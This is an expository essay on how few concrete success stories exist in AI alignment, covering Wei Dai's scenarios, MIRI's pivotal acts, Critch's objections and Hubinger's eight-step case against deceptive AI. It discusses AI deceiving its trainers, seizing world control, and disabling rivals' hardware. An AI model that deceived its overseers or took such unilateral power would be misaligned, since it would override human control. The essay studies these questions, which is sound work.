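# How the scarcity of concrete AI success stories shaped alignment strategy

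## What a success story for AI is, and in what sense they are scarce

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It gets harder as systems become more capable than the people who build them, and it is hardest for superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Some researchers fear that a misaligned superintelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They have described in some detail how this might happen, but they have written less about how the arrival of very powerful AI might end well, and that writing has attracted less attention.

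The imbalance may have affected alignment strategy, meaning the field's choices about what to research, which policies to push for and what kind of success to aim for. This is plausible because people plan around the futures they can picture. But other causes could explain the same choices, and we would need to define some terms before testing the idea.

A failure story, which researchers also call a threat model, describes the steps by which the arrival of very powerful AI ends in catastrophe. *Threat Models (AI)*, a page that collects posts from the web forum LessWrong, cites the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who says a threat model ideally has two parts: a development model of how people build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across most cognitive work), and a risk model of how AGI then leads to existential catastrophe. *How we could stumble into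 AI catastrophe*, from Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, gives an example. In its scenario, the world prepares little, and catastrophe happens even though companies test their systems, which need some level of safety to sell. Karnofsky presents the piece as a way to help readers visualize possibilities and leaves the arguments to other essays.

A success story for AI is a step-by-step account of how the arrival of very powerful AI ends well. Several other kinds of writing resemble it.

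A utopia describes a good future but not how to reach it. *What Success Might Look Like* opens with Alice, the chief executive of a superintelligence lab, ordering breakfast through a copy of her company's AI while the core system does research that she cannot understand. This scene helps readers decide whether they would want to live in that world, but on its own it gives them no reason to expect that world to come about. A success story still needs to describe a good future, and that future has to be stable. A commenter on *What success looks like* (2022), a set of scenarios in which AI goes well, found a stable failure easy to picture, because if everyone is dead they are likely to stay dead. The commenter was less sure how to model a stable success, and asked whether one aligned AGI would be enough.

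A research agenda can set out what to work on without describing how the work leads to an ending. It need not specify who builds the first dangerous system, what that builder's rivals do in the meantime, or how anyone would know that the danger had passed. In episode *45* (2025) of AXRP, an interview podcast on AI risk, Samuel Albanie described the long safety paper that he and colleagues at Google DeepMind had written as a technical research agenda for some of the severe risks from AGI.

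Forecasts are the easiest to confuse with success stories. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, is a detailed scenario of AI development with two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". They aimed for predictive accuracy and said they were not recommending anything; in a footnote Kokotajlo and Lifland even hope that the events will not happen. In July 2026 the same team published a success story, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to slow down and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed writing to both, describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) as a wish list and a road map, not another prediction. Kokotajlo argued, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), that it is still good to recommend what would be good when the audience will probably not listen.

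The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is harder to classify. It was meant to reach a good outcome, and it was more difficult to write than the race ending because it had to start from a bad situation. Yet Rodriguez and Cox, writing for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, summarize *AI 2027* as ending in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and Alexander summarizes it as oligarchy or extinction. Whether the slowdown counts as a success depends on how good an ending has to be, and so does any count of success stories.

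### Wei Dai's five stories

Wei Dai's "AI Safety 'Success Stories'", from September 2019, is the oldest post under *AI Success Models*, LessWrong's tag for accounts of things going well. Wei Dai had noticed that safety researchers used similar phrases to describe different long-term goals, so he asked each of them for a scenario in which their line of research contributes to a good outcome. He described five such scenarios that he had heard over the years.

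- **Sovereign singleton.** An autonomous, superhumanly intelligent AGI takes over the world and optimizes it according to some specification of human values.
- **Pivotal tool.** People use an AGI that answers questions or carries out assigned tasks to perform one limited but decisive act. The AGI then stops and waits for instructions.
- **Corrigible contender.** A semi-autonomous AGI has no long-term preferences of its own and acts on the short-term preferences of its users. It competes for resources and influence with comparable AGIs that serve other people, and with unaligned ones if any exist.
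- **Interim quality-of-life improver.** World powers agree to limit AI capabilities so that safety researchers have more time. In the meantime people use relatively safe, limited AIs to cure diseases and solve other pressing problems.
- **Research assistant.** A project with a small lead builds AIs that help with safety or capability research, and so enlarges its lead.

Wei Dai then compared the five in a table, most of which is below. He called the first two rows his own subjective estimates.

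| | Sovereign singleton | Pivotal tool | Corrigible contender | Interim improver | Research assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the safety problems | Very high | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Reliance on human safety | Low | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Capability lead required | High | High | None | None | Low |
| Can afford to lose capability for safety | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Some |
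| Needs strong global coordination | No | No | No | Yes | No |

"Human safety", the least familiar entry, refers to the risk that the people in control of a powerful AI will judge badly. Their power may grow faster than their moral understanding, or they may accept a persuasive argument that is wrong. The sovereign singleton relies on people least once it is running, but it poses by far the hardest technical problem, because its builders must specify human values well enough to give it control of the world. The pivotal tool is technically easier but relies entirely on its operators' judgment.

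The two low-difficulty stories each have another drawback. The interim improver is the only one of the five that depends on strong global coordination. The research assistant is incomplete, since Wei Dai describes it as preparing the way for one of the other, more definitive stories.

Readers disputed some of these entries. One thought the pivotal tool relied little on human safety, because he imagined highly competent and careful people using it. The reply in the comments was that careful operators make failure less likely, but the story still depends on them. Shah, whom Wei Dai credited with the interim improver, did not think it always required strong coordination. He could imagine a world where safe AIs stayed competitive and little coordination was needed, and another where unaligned AI was so easy to build that a great deal was needed. The coordination needed from governments can therefore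 vary widely within the same story, depending on assumptions that the table leaves out.

Which research matters also depends on the choice of story. Work on safe oracles, which are AIs that only answer questions, covers much of the technical problem in the pivotal tool story. The project in that story has a large lead, so it can accept an oracle weaker than an unsafe rival's system, and it needs only enough good answers to carry out the decisive act. The work is also useful in the research assistant story, since Wei Dai lists oracles among the possible helpers. In the interim improver story, oracles could be among the limited AIs people use while the agreement holds, though the agreement provides most of the protection.

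The same work is nearly irrelevant to the corrigible contender, which has to compete with rivals. A system that only answers questions gives up capabilities that the contender needs, according to Wei Dai's table. The builders of a sovereign singleton would still have to specify human values, and a safe oracle helps them only if they can use its answers to do that.

One commenter objected that it was too early in the field's development for such distinctions, and that most technical work could contribute to most of the stories. Another partly agreed, but thought that particular scenarios motivated a lot of research, and gave safe oracles and the pivotal tool as an example. If so, a missing success story could leave useful research undone because nobody sees its purpose.

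### Four kinds of shortage

People who complain that success stories are scarce may mean that there are few, that the existing ones lack detail, that they are not credible, or that the field has not agreed on any. The evidence is different for each of these claims.

A rough count using the forum's tags suggests that failure stories outnumber success stories, but not overwhelmingly. The success tag lists 33 posts from September 2019 to April 2024, and the threat-model tag lists about a hundred. Both tags are applied loosely. The threat-model posts include one on whether a prion disease of deer will spread to humans and another on free software, while the success posts include three open questions and many proposals for technical research. Judging by their titles, only about ten of the 33 success posts present a scenario or a case for success. LessWrong's *AI Risk Concrete Stories*, a tag for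 narratives of catastrophe, allows a narrower comparison. Around September 2025 it had 44 posts, and the success tag had 32. The 44 included several instalments of one series and a news item about a British prime minister.

The gap in attention is wider. "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a 2022 post by the prominent pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky, has more than a thousand points on the forum. The highest-scoring post under the success tag has a little over two hundred. That post is an overview of eleven proposals for building safe AI, which makes it closer to a survey of research than to a story.

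The complaint about detail is stronger. LessWrong's success tag describes its contents as high-level overviews, so far, that leave out many of the details. Wei Dai gave each of his stories a short paragraph. He omitted a sixth candidate, an economy that runs on many separate AI services instead of general agents, partly because he could not visualize it clearly enough to fill in the table. Failure stories already had a *Threat Model Literature Review* by November 2022. But *AI 2027* says that very few people had even tried to describe a plausible path through superintelligence, good or bad. Part of the shortage, then, is a shortage of concrete writing about the future in general, and that part can hardly explain a tilt towards pessimism. Plan A has since added a detailed hopeful story, which Alexander describes as a year-by-year account up to 2040 with more than a dozen supplements.

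A success story can be complete in every step and still not convince readers that anyone will take the first one. Plan A is an example. It assumes that the United States makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it naturally would. Much of the work goes into explaining why China would accept the deal and how each side could check on the other. Alexander, an admirer, still calls the middle of the scenario a pleasant fantasy.

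There was also little agreement on a plan. Of Wei Dai's five stories, two need one project to have a commanding lead, one assumes open competition, and one requires governments to restrain competition. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* questioned people knowledgeable about AI governance and its long-term effects, and received 107 responses. The survey asked each respondent for a high-level plan by which humanity could manage the arrival of AI well, and it described limited strategic clarity as a key bottleneck for the field.

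In October 2022, a user named Krieger posted a question titled "Any further work on AI Safety Success Stories?" Krieger had found numerous frameworks for assessing technical alignment proposals, but no comparable account of the political and social path by which civilization would survive. Wei Dai's post did not fill the gap, because it dealt mostly with the form the AI would take and little with how the world would get there. Krieger argued that nobody could properly judge a non-technical proposal without such an account. For instance, a plan to get AI companies to cooperate makes no sense for someone who also thinks that cooperative regulation is hopeless.

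"AI Safety Endgame Stories" was written the week before to address exactly this question, and its author replied in the thread. He wanted stories sorted by their assumptions, such as a world without serious AI treaties or one in which a single company is far ahead, and thought the field was far from having a bet on each plausible world. With eight points and six comments, the thread is weak evidence of a general demand, but it shows precisely what was missing, which was routes to success through institutions.

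### What would show an influence

The shortage may have made people favour pivotal acts, which are single actions, usually by one AI project, that decisively improve humanity's chance of avoiding AI catastrophe. It may have raised P(doom), a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It may also have left the field with vague theories of victory. A theory of victory combines a safe end state with a plausible strategy for reaching it.

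The most direct evidence would be people giving the shortage as their reason. Krieger did so in the same thread. Krieger said the pivotal-act framing still seemed necessary, perhaps partly because supporters of gradual measures, such as regulation or better communication between AI companies, did not state clearly how much time their proposals would gain or under what assumptions. This is one reader's tentative remark, and the people who invented or promoted the idea may have had quite different reasons.

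Dates are a second kind of evidence, and they fit the hypothesis poorly. Pivotal acts were already familiar when Wei Dai wrote in 2019; he linked to an existing article on them and included the pivotal tool among his success stories. A pivotal act is part of a success story, so a shortage of such stories could at most have left it with few competitors. Of the 33 posts under the success tag, 19 date from 2022, and 13 of those appeared after Yudkowsky's pessimistic "AGI Ruin" in June. Pessimism may have prompted people to write success stories, the reverse of the suspected influence, although a general surge of interest in AI risk that year could also have produced the cluster.

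Individual cases can also help, particularly those of people whose stories and moods do not match. Karnofsky had a success story but was not an optimist. His *Success without dignity* (2023) describes how humanity might avoid catastrophe largely by luck, but he still considered danger likely by default, though not assured. Alexander had been in something like despair for a year or two, and Plan A struck him as the best hope of doing something good. This suggests that the plan influenced him, but he attributed his despair to a forecast of very rapid AI progress and to the poor record of attempts to hold technology back, and he gave no probability before or after.

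The opposite case is someone who has no story but remains hopeful. Alexander complains about people who would regulate AI a little more or a little less and react to events as they come, without any picture of where AI is heading. If they are calm because they doubt that superintelligence is near, they do not test the hypothesis. The people who would count against it expect superintelligence soon and think it will probably end well, but cannot describe how.

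## Pivotal acts: what they are and why they were proposed

The idea of a pivotal act comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley research nonprofit he co-founded. The usual reference is *Pivotal act*, a 2015 article on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky was writing background material on alignment. The article defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". It uses the term more narrowly than that definition suggests, for actions that change what determines whether humanity wins, and excludes actions that only improve the odds a little.

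In one of Arbital's examples, an AI can build very advanced devices but cannot model human minds in any detail. Its operators use it to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run the copies at ten thousand times normal speed. The researchers still have to solve alignment and might fail, so the upload does not itself save the world. But they now have almost unlimited time to check their work, whereas before the upload they were racing everyone else at equal speed. Arbital considers the upload pivotal because the best strategy after it is drastically different from the best strategy before it.

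Other candidates are enhancing human intelligence well beyond that of today's smartest people and building a limited AI that prevents hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. Curing cancer and making a billion dollars on the stock market do not count, because neither would change the danger from AI. The article treats a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

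Arbital also compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good ones and black for catastrophic ones. Dealing continues until an ace or some other card ends the game. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, and a card that slows the dealing by 1% hardly matters.

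The definition is strict because researchers have incentives to loosen it. If a funder worried about extinction offers grants for AI safety, applicants will be tempted to propose papers they know they can finish, such as one on who is liable when a factory machine crushes a worker, and then argue that the topic indirectly affects extinction. Such arguments are easy to make because almost any research contributes to something broad, like mathematical progress or goodwill between nations, that may in turn help with AI. Arbital therefore calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning one that people should take care not to stretch.

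A drawback of this strict definition is that it excludes small changes that add up. Eighty changes that each add one percentage point would also take the deck from 10% to 90% red, yet none of them would count as pivotal. Critics of pivotal acts mostly think safety could come from many small changes like these.

### The argument for one decisive task

Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" puts the argument most forcefully, starting from the number of projects that will be able to build dangerous AI. Chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so he expected that two years after the leading group could destroy the world, five others could too. Restraint by all the leading companies would only postpone the problem unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

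The argument then assumes that at least one of these groups will be careless. This does not require much pessimism, because one failure is enough and careful work takes time.

A careful group cannot solve the problem by building a harmless AI, because that would not stop other groups from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky thought that an AI that was safe because it was weak could not stop them. He saw no reason to think there was a task easy enough for a weak AI and decisive enough to stop everyone else, yet impossible for people to carry out today without AI.

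The careful group could also try to build a fully autonomous superintelligence that acts on human values, which would end the danger if it worked. MIRI considered this much too hard for a first attempt. Each added capability is one more thing to align and one more way to fail, so a system that does one limited task should be easier to make safe. But a limited system can also be too weak to help. Google Maps is safe, for example, but nobody can use it to end the danger from AI. Arbital therefore makes the pivotal act the central question for research on limited AI, and says researchers should look for a decisive task that builders can accomplish without giving the system the more dangerous abilities.

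The conclusion is that the first careful project with a powerful enough system should use it for one task that ends the danger, or at least suspends it for long enough. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that disables the hardware that other projects need. He said he did not advocate this, and offered it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the system would have to be. He also used the example to test alignment proposals by asking whether they would work on a system that strong, and in his view many would not.

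The argument depends heavily on the claim that only an AI project can stop the careless groups. If governments could do it, the conclusion would not follow even if the premises were all true. "AGI Ruin" gives this possibility only a few sentences.

### Reasoning backward from a good ending

A calmer version of the argument appears in a fundraising post by MIRI (2017), under the heading "Strategic background". MIRI began with the outcome it wanted and asked for the likeliest way in which that outcome might occur. It then asked the same question about the answer, and continued until it reached something that people could work on at the time. The chain runs backward from the distant future:

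1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future would be and brings it about.
2. To do this without haste, it needs a stable period in which to gain knowledge and judgment.
3. Before the stable period can begin, someone has to end the period of acute risk from AI.
4. Ending the acute risk takes some new technology.
5. The likeliest way to get that technology in time is to have AGI systems carry out a small set of specific science and engineering tasks.
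6. This requires a "minimal aligned AGI", which is an aligned system with no more capability than the job needs.
7. Such a system would come from a trustworthy project that has a lead over its rivals and understands in detail how its own system solves problems.
8. For that to be possible, researchers have to steer early towards designs that are easy to understand and align.

MIRI's own research addressed the last step. Steps 4 to 6 describe a pivotal act without using the term, and the whole chain is a success story, with a route and a stable ending. It is also more detailed than the "pivotal tool" that Wei Dai described two years later. MIRI deliberately said little about the good future itself, because it thought that anyone who rushed to lock in a particular vision would probably make catastrophic mistakes.

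Some readers mistook the list for MIRI's plan. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explained that MIRI was not trying to build AGI, and that the list described "what we'd be least surprised to see happen in the world" if things went well. Such a story can be the best one available and still be very unlikely. MIRI gave no probability for it, and did not believe that any existing project met all its conditions for the leading group. These included strong security and a command structure in which non-technical managers could not interfere if the technical leaders needed to delete the code or abandon the project.

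MIRI's method can also mislead. Suppose one route accounts for 30% of the ways things could go well, and seven others account for 10% each. Someone who asks for the likeliest route will choose the first, although 70% of the successes come from the others. MIRI partly allowed for this, noting in a footnote that other paths were less probable but still deserved some of the world's resources. The footnote did not name these paths, and when a reader of the clarifications asked what some of them looked like, no one in the thread answered.

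### Critch's objections

The best-known criticism comes from Andrew Critch, an alignment researcher who had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought that a careful AI project should forcibly shut down the others. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) agreed with them that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the world let other projects continue after one group had built a safe system, one of those projects would probably cause extinction eventually. But he disagreed that the group with the safe system had to stop the others itself. He argued that well before AGI, a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

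Critch also thought that merely intending such an act would do harm, even if the lab never carried it out. A lab that plans to attack its competitors has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. These people will find it hard to cooperate with other institutions, and as the lab grows they will begin to distrust each other. If they ever control a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them. As staff change jobs, news of the plan spreads, so competitors fear for their own safety and take more risks to build such a system first.

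He wanted humanity to be able to shut down hardware in an emergency, for example if an AI had escaped onto the internet, but he objected to AGI companies being the ones to plan it.

These arguments apply to acts of force, but Arbital's list also includes acts that do not require attacking anyone, such as uploading fifty researchers. Rivals might well be alarmed, though, by a lab whose researchers could suddenly think ten thousand times faster than their own.

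One commenter on Critch's post shared his dislike of aggressive unilateral action but thought he had missed the main disagreement. The commenter said that people who talk about pivotal acts imagine a world like the present one, in which they worry about AI and most organisations do not. Telling them that this is a job for the United Nations does not help if they cannot make the United Nations care. As the commenter put it, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another commenter suspected that most supporters of pivotal acts would admit that one will probably fail, but consider regulation even less likely to work.

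A third commenter described a trade-off between technical and political ability. A group with unlimited technical ability could do what it liked without persuading anyone, and a group with unlimited political power would not need the technology. Any realistic strategy needs some of both, and the less it has of one, the more it needs of the other. Critch welcomed this as an improvement on what had been an either-or debate.

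Another commenter questioned a premise that Critch had conceded, suggesting that if the first powerful AI is safe, its owners might protect people from later, unsafe systems through better defences and deterrence, without shutting anyone down. This depends on whether attack is much easier than defence and whether the careful project can stay ahead while it spends time on safety.

Two months later, Critch proposed an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). He kept the idea that humanity needs a large change of direction but dropped the idea that a single actor should bring it about. A pivotal process, in his terms, reaches the same outcome through many people and institutions. His example was an "immune system" for AI, made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that can physically disable equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would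 be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it.

Critch accepted Yudkowsky's claim that no weak act would be enough, but he concluded that nobody should aim to be the single actor who changes the world's direction, because any actor able to do that must be dangerously powerful. He thought a distributed process would be safer because it can proceed piece by piece, and easier because it would alarm fewer people, though he did not predict that it would succeed.

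Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking who would run the network, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. "It's easy for things to sound less scary when they're vague", he wrote, and he had chosen his own frightening example to be frank. The complaint was fair, because Critch had asked readers to assume that the immune system would work so that he could concentrate on how it might come about. When a commenter who builds hardware and software systems took the example literally, it became obvious that nobody had said what would count as rogue AI, how often the alarm would be false, or what a system based in the United States should do about an AI that appeared to be in China.

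A comment in defence of pivotal acts, also under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, argued that a project that never attempts one is safer in the sense that it is less likely to cause a catastrophe itself, but that a catastrophe may still be just as likely to happen. The commenter compared this with American regulators who blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which reduced the harm from bad tests but did much more harm through the lack of testing. The commenter was willing to choose a pivotal process over a pivotal act if it proved most likely to succeed, but argued that flaws are harder to spot in proposals with many actors and steps, and that any extra delay would fall on the most careful projects, which were probably slower already.

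### A tidy problem in place of a messy one

By this time people were also arguing about what the term meant. In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the forum user Raemon complained that most people had picked it up from context after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021, and that many now used it for anything that would delay AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter pointed out that such a delay can be part of a pivotal act if somebody has a plan for using the time. If the plan needs six years, a six-year delay is enough. Raemon had raised this with people who proposed delays, and they seemed not to have realized that they needed such a plan.

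Another commenter wanted people to stop using the term because it "nudges people to come up with heroic actions". He called it a wrong-way reduction, which replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve. He challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence, so that one failure does not lead to the next. A team of heroic firefighters might occasionally save the plant, but most of its safety comes from those measures. He expected something similar with AI, partly because developers will want some kinds of alignment for commercial reasons, though he did not claim that this would be enough.

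Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the rarity of heroic acts in history is weak evidence about a new technology with its own causes and effects. He thought the tidy problem was no harder than the messy one, but that its difficulty was easier to see because people had to specify the sequence of events.

The power-plant comparison helps the critic less than it first appears to, because engineers can learn from accidents and near misses, whereas Yudkowsky's case rests on the claim that the first serious failure with a superintelligence would be fatal. But Bensinger's answer does not show that small improvements cannot add up. Whether they can depends on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous and how much warning people get, which a definition cannot settle.

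Raemon took a middle position. He did not insist on the pivotal-act framing, but he thought it captured something important: humanity has to leave the period of acute risk somehow, and many plans that sound helpful do not achieve this even when combined. The critic agreed that it was worth asking what the safe outcome is supposed to be, but still rejected the assumption that many small changes generally do not add up.

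*Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, a 2023 post, again changed what counts as a pivotal act. Under its definition, a person who starts a process that will eventually create the right controls has already performed one. By that definition, successfully launching one of Critch's pivotal processes would also be a pivotal act. The remaining dispute is over who should act and whether they may use force.

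Holden Karnofsky preferred a different question from the start. His *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis* (2022) defined the deployment problem as the question of how and when to build and deploy powerful AI without knowing how safe it is or how close others are to having their own. Companies and governments would face this question repeatedly, and it can be asked without the assumption that any single decision will be final.

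Karnofsky explained in *Success without dignity* that he could see other ways for things to go well and did not want the pivotal-act framing to constrain him. Researchers might find a cheap alignment method that everybody adopts. Someone might demonstrate the danger so convincingly that governments impose strict standards and monitoring. AI might also become so good at finding and repairing security holes that defenders gain the advantage over attackers. In each case, aligned systems could come to outnumber misaligned ones, and people could use that advantage to keep the misaligned ones rare. Karnofsky granted that many readers would find this vague and wishful, but the account at least describes how the danger might shrink without one project having to end it.

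### Were gradual endings rejected, or never written?

The pivotal act replaced an older, more ambitious success story at MIRI, so a shortage of such stories does not seem to have produced it. MIRI's earlier goal was to build a fully autonomous AI that would act on human values. A commenter on *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* described the change as a move from a one-step view to a two-step view, with a limited AI first and the autonomous one later. MIRI probably made the change because it had come to see the earlier goal as too difficult.

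Some evidence also suggests that Yudkowsky considered gentler routes. "AGI Ruin" dismisses voluntary restraint by the leading companies, reliance on weak systems, and the use of AI to improve public debate. But it discusses each only briefly, and it does not examine a treaty or a system of regulation in enough detail to show where it would fail.

MIRI may have done more of this in private. The 2017 post promised further explanation, and a reader later pointed out that none had appeared. The reply, in the comments on *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, was that some of the topics were sensitive and that MIRI had repeatedly failed to put its thoughts into a form it felt comfortable publishing. The same reader said that MIRI had never explained why it adopted the two-step view. Outsiders therefore could not see the comparison that was supposed to justify that view.

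Even people who favoured pivotal acts thought this comparison was missing. The long defence under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* says there had not been "very much serious analysis and debate about pathways". This supports a weaker form of the hypothesis. The shortage of success stories probably did not create the idea of pivotal acts, but it may have helped the idea survive criticism, because the critics had nothing equally specific to offer. Krieger's complaint about vague gradual proposals fits this well, as does a comment under *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that asked Critch to write out the "many viable options" for regulation he had mentioned.

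Vagueness can also have the opposite effect. In the comments on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, Bensinger argued that people who refuse to be concrete never have to face trade-offs or unpleasant realities, and so feel more optimistic than they should. If he was right, the gradual routes escaped criticism because they lacked detail, and more detailed stories about them might have made people more pessimistic.

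The strict definition may also have discouraged gradual stories. One commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* complained that it rules out asking which small shifts would together change the outcome. People who accept the definition will tend to discard such ideas before developing them, in which case the concept of a pivotal act would be one cause of the shortage of success stories. The effect cannot have been very strong, since Critch developed pivotal processes in direct response to the concept.

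Distrust of institutions explains MIRI's choice at least as well as any lack of stories. A supporter who thinks governments will never act in time, or who expects AI to improve very suddenly, has a reason to prefer a single project, however well somebody describes the treaty. One commenter suspected that some of the field's founders doubted regulation because of their libertarian background. Shorter forecasts may have strengthened the preference. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that senior staff now thought AGI was likely to arrive sooner than they had previously expected, which would leave less time for politics. This change in forecasts can't be the origin of the idea, because the Arbital article is two years older.

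### What MIRI recommends now

MIRI has since changed its recommendation. In 2020 it judged that the research programme it had started in 2017 had largely failed. According to a later strategy update, it spent part of 2021 and 2022 looking for more promising plans. Since 2023 it has put policy and communications ahead of research, and it now calls for an international halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, MIRI's Malo Bourgon said that most AI companies explicitly aim to build superintelligence, and he described today's chatbots as a stepping stone to it.

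Pivotal acts are no longer central to this position. Governments would have to bring about the halt together, and they would not need an aligned AGI to do it. The halt resembles the monitoring world government that Arbital treated as a borderline case, and is even closer to one of Critch's pivotal processes. It also has the gap that Raemon noticed in other proposals for delay, because a halt only gains time, and somebody still has to use that time to solve alignment or find another way out.

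MIRI still puts ending the acute danger before decisions about the long-run future, as it did in 2017, but it now assigns the first task to governments. It made this change after losing confidence in its technical programme. The change came about three years before *AI 2040: Plan A* appeared, so MIRI did not need a success story that detailed to adopt a political route.

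## Whether having no plan is a reason to expect failure

While MIRI was losing confidence in its research programme, Yudkowsky began to treat the lack of a plan as a sign that humanity would fail. He reasoned that worlds that survive the arrival of superintelligence have a workable plan for it, and that ours has none, so it will probably not survive. He never stated the argument in this form, but its parts appear in three pieces from 2021 and 2022.

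The earliest is *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), a transcript of an online chat with anonymized guests. One guest asked Yudkowsky how he would reassign alignment researchers if he were in charge. He did not know, and wrote, "I don't actually see a way out through hard work alone." Another guest suggested making the public afraid of AI research to slow down every project. Yudkowsky asked what the delay would be for if everyone died at the end, and doubted that the idea had "a visualized victorious endgame".

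In April 2022 he went further, writing that survival was out of reach and that people should instead help humanity "die with dignity". He defined dignity as an improvement in the log odds of survival. A project that doubles the odds earns one bit of dignity, whether it raises them from one in a million to two in a million or from 1:4 to 1:2. On this view, people should keep working, but without pretending that their work will probably be enough.

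"AGI Ruin" followed in June. Most of its forty-three points concern other difficulties, above all the need to align a dangerous system on the first serious attempt, but the second-last begins "There's no plan." Yudkowsky argued that a surviving world would have had a written, public plan decades earlier, whereas every candidate in our world failed as soon as he pointed out its flaws. People in a surviving world would also look for flaws in their own plans rather than leave that to "one tired guy with health problems". He added that many of these better worlds would die anyway, so he considered a plan nearly necessary for survival but far from sufficient.

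These pieces do not suggest that he became pessimistic because he lacked a success story. When a guest in the 2021 chat asked whether the outlook was grim for technical or social reasons, he said technical, since even a few cooperating projects could not align a powerful enough system in time. He also discounted hopeful schemes heavily. He wrote in April that so much can go wrong in the field that a scheme that seemed even to him sure to work might have a 50% chance in practice, and one that seemed 40% likely to work had no chance. By that rule, a dozen more moderately plausible success stories would not have changed his estimate.

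### Hubinger's positive case

The claim that nobody had a plan met resistance at once. In the comments on the discussion, Adam Shimi objected that Yudkowsky and MIRI dismissed "prosaic" alignment (aligning systems built with current machine-learning methods) and that nobody had ever given a good argument that it was impossible. Other commenters replied that Yudkowsky thought it was doomed because people would not manage it in time, not because it was impossible. Ben Pace then asked Shimi for "the success story you're acting under", and said that Shimi did not have to be certain of it. Shimi's first reaction was that this was the wrong question, but he named some research he found promising.

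A full answer came the same month from Evan Hubinger of MIRI, who posts as evhub, in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021). Hubinger described himself as relatively pessimistic, but he believed that current methods offered a plausible route with no fundamental obstacles. It had eight steps:

1. Describe a simple class of agents that can do everything people want from an advanced AI but never have a reason to deceive. Hubinger's best guess was a "myopic" agent, which cares only about its next action and not about the long-term consequences.
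2. Find a way to tell whether a given model belongs to this class. The test only has to work on models that are not already deceptive.
3. Find a training procedure that never takes a model out of the class.
4. Use the test to steer a model into the class early in training, before it is capable of deception.
5. Combine steps 3 and 4 into an argument by induction. The model starts in the class and no training step removes it, so developers can train it for any task without making it deceptive.
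6. Test the model on many examples and retrain it wherever it fails. Because it is not deceptive, good behaviour in the tests is real evidence of good behaviour in similar situations.
7. Persuade the leading AI company to build its most powerful systems this way. Other companies tend to copy the leader, as they did with large language models, so the most powerful AIs in the world would all be aligned.
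8. Use those systems to design their successors and to end the period in which a small, careless group could still build a misaligned AI.

He left the last step vague on purpose, since aligned systems would be available to help with it. He expected step 2 to be the hardest and step 7 the next hardest. He argued that researchers "know some ways in which we might succeed", all of which take hard work, and that this is better than having no idea, but he did not claim that the whole sequence would probably work.

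Yudkowsky commented that step 1 was the real problem, and that discussing the other steps was like discussing what to do after belling the cat. He argued that a decisive task, such as designing molecular machinery, has effects that unfold over hours and days, so whatever does the task has to plan that far ahead, even if its components are short-sighted. Hubinger, who expected step 1 to be among the easiest, answered that an agent can reason about the distant future without having goals about it. It might, for example, work out what a trusted but impossibly slow network of human advisers would do, and care only about matching their answer.

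The commenter dxu, arguing on Yudkowsky's behalf, objected that an agent that copies the advisers roughly may lose the planning ability that makes them useful, while one that copies them exactly will deceive whenever they would. Hubinger replied that the agent should copy advisers who would not deceive. Yudkowsky thought that accurate copies would arrive many years too late, and that inaccurate ones would kill everyone if people gave them enough work to do. Hubinger agreed that plain imitation was unsafe, because a model can behave like the advisers in training while pursuing some other goal. He had included the later steps to rule that out.

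Other readers objected to particular steps. Richard Ngo asked why the goal of imitation would be any easier to instil than the goal of doing what people want. Hubinger answered that researchers could already build short-sighted optimizers, at least weak ones, whereas nobody knew how to build one that obeys people at any level of ability. Anthony DiGiovanni doubted step 3, because a model that helps train a more capable successor might produce one that can deceive, so the test would guarantee nothing. Quintin Pope doubted step 7, arguing that companies had copied the leading approach to language models because it gave the best results and would not copy a safer method that gave worse ones.

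Hubinger's post was a plan in the ordinary sense. It described a path from current methods to something like an ending, and its critics could say exactly where they thought it would fail. They had not shown that they were right, although Hubinger had not shown that the first step was possible. Yudkowsky wrote "There's no plan" seven months after this exchange. He knew of at least one candidate by then, so he must have meant that none survived his criticism.

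### A list of miracles

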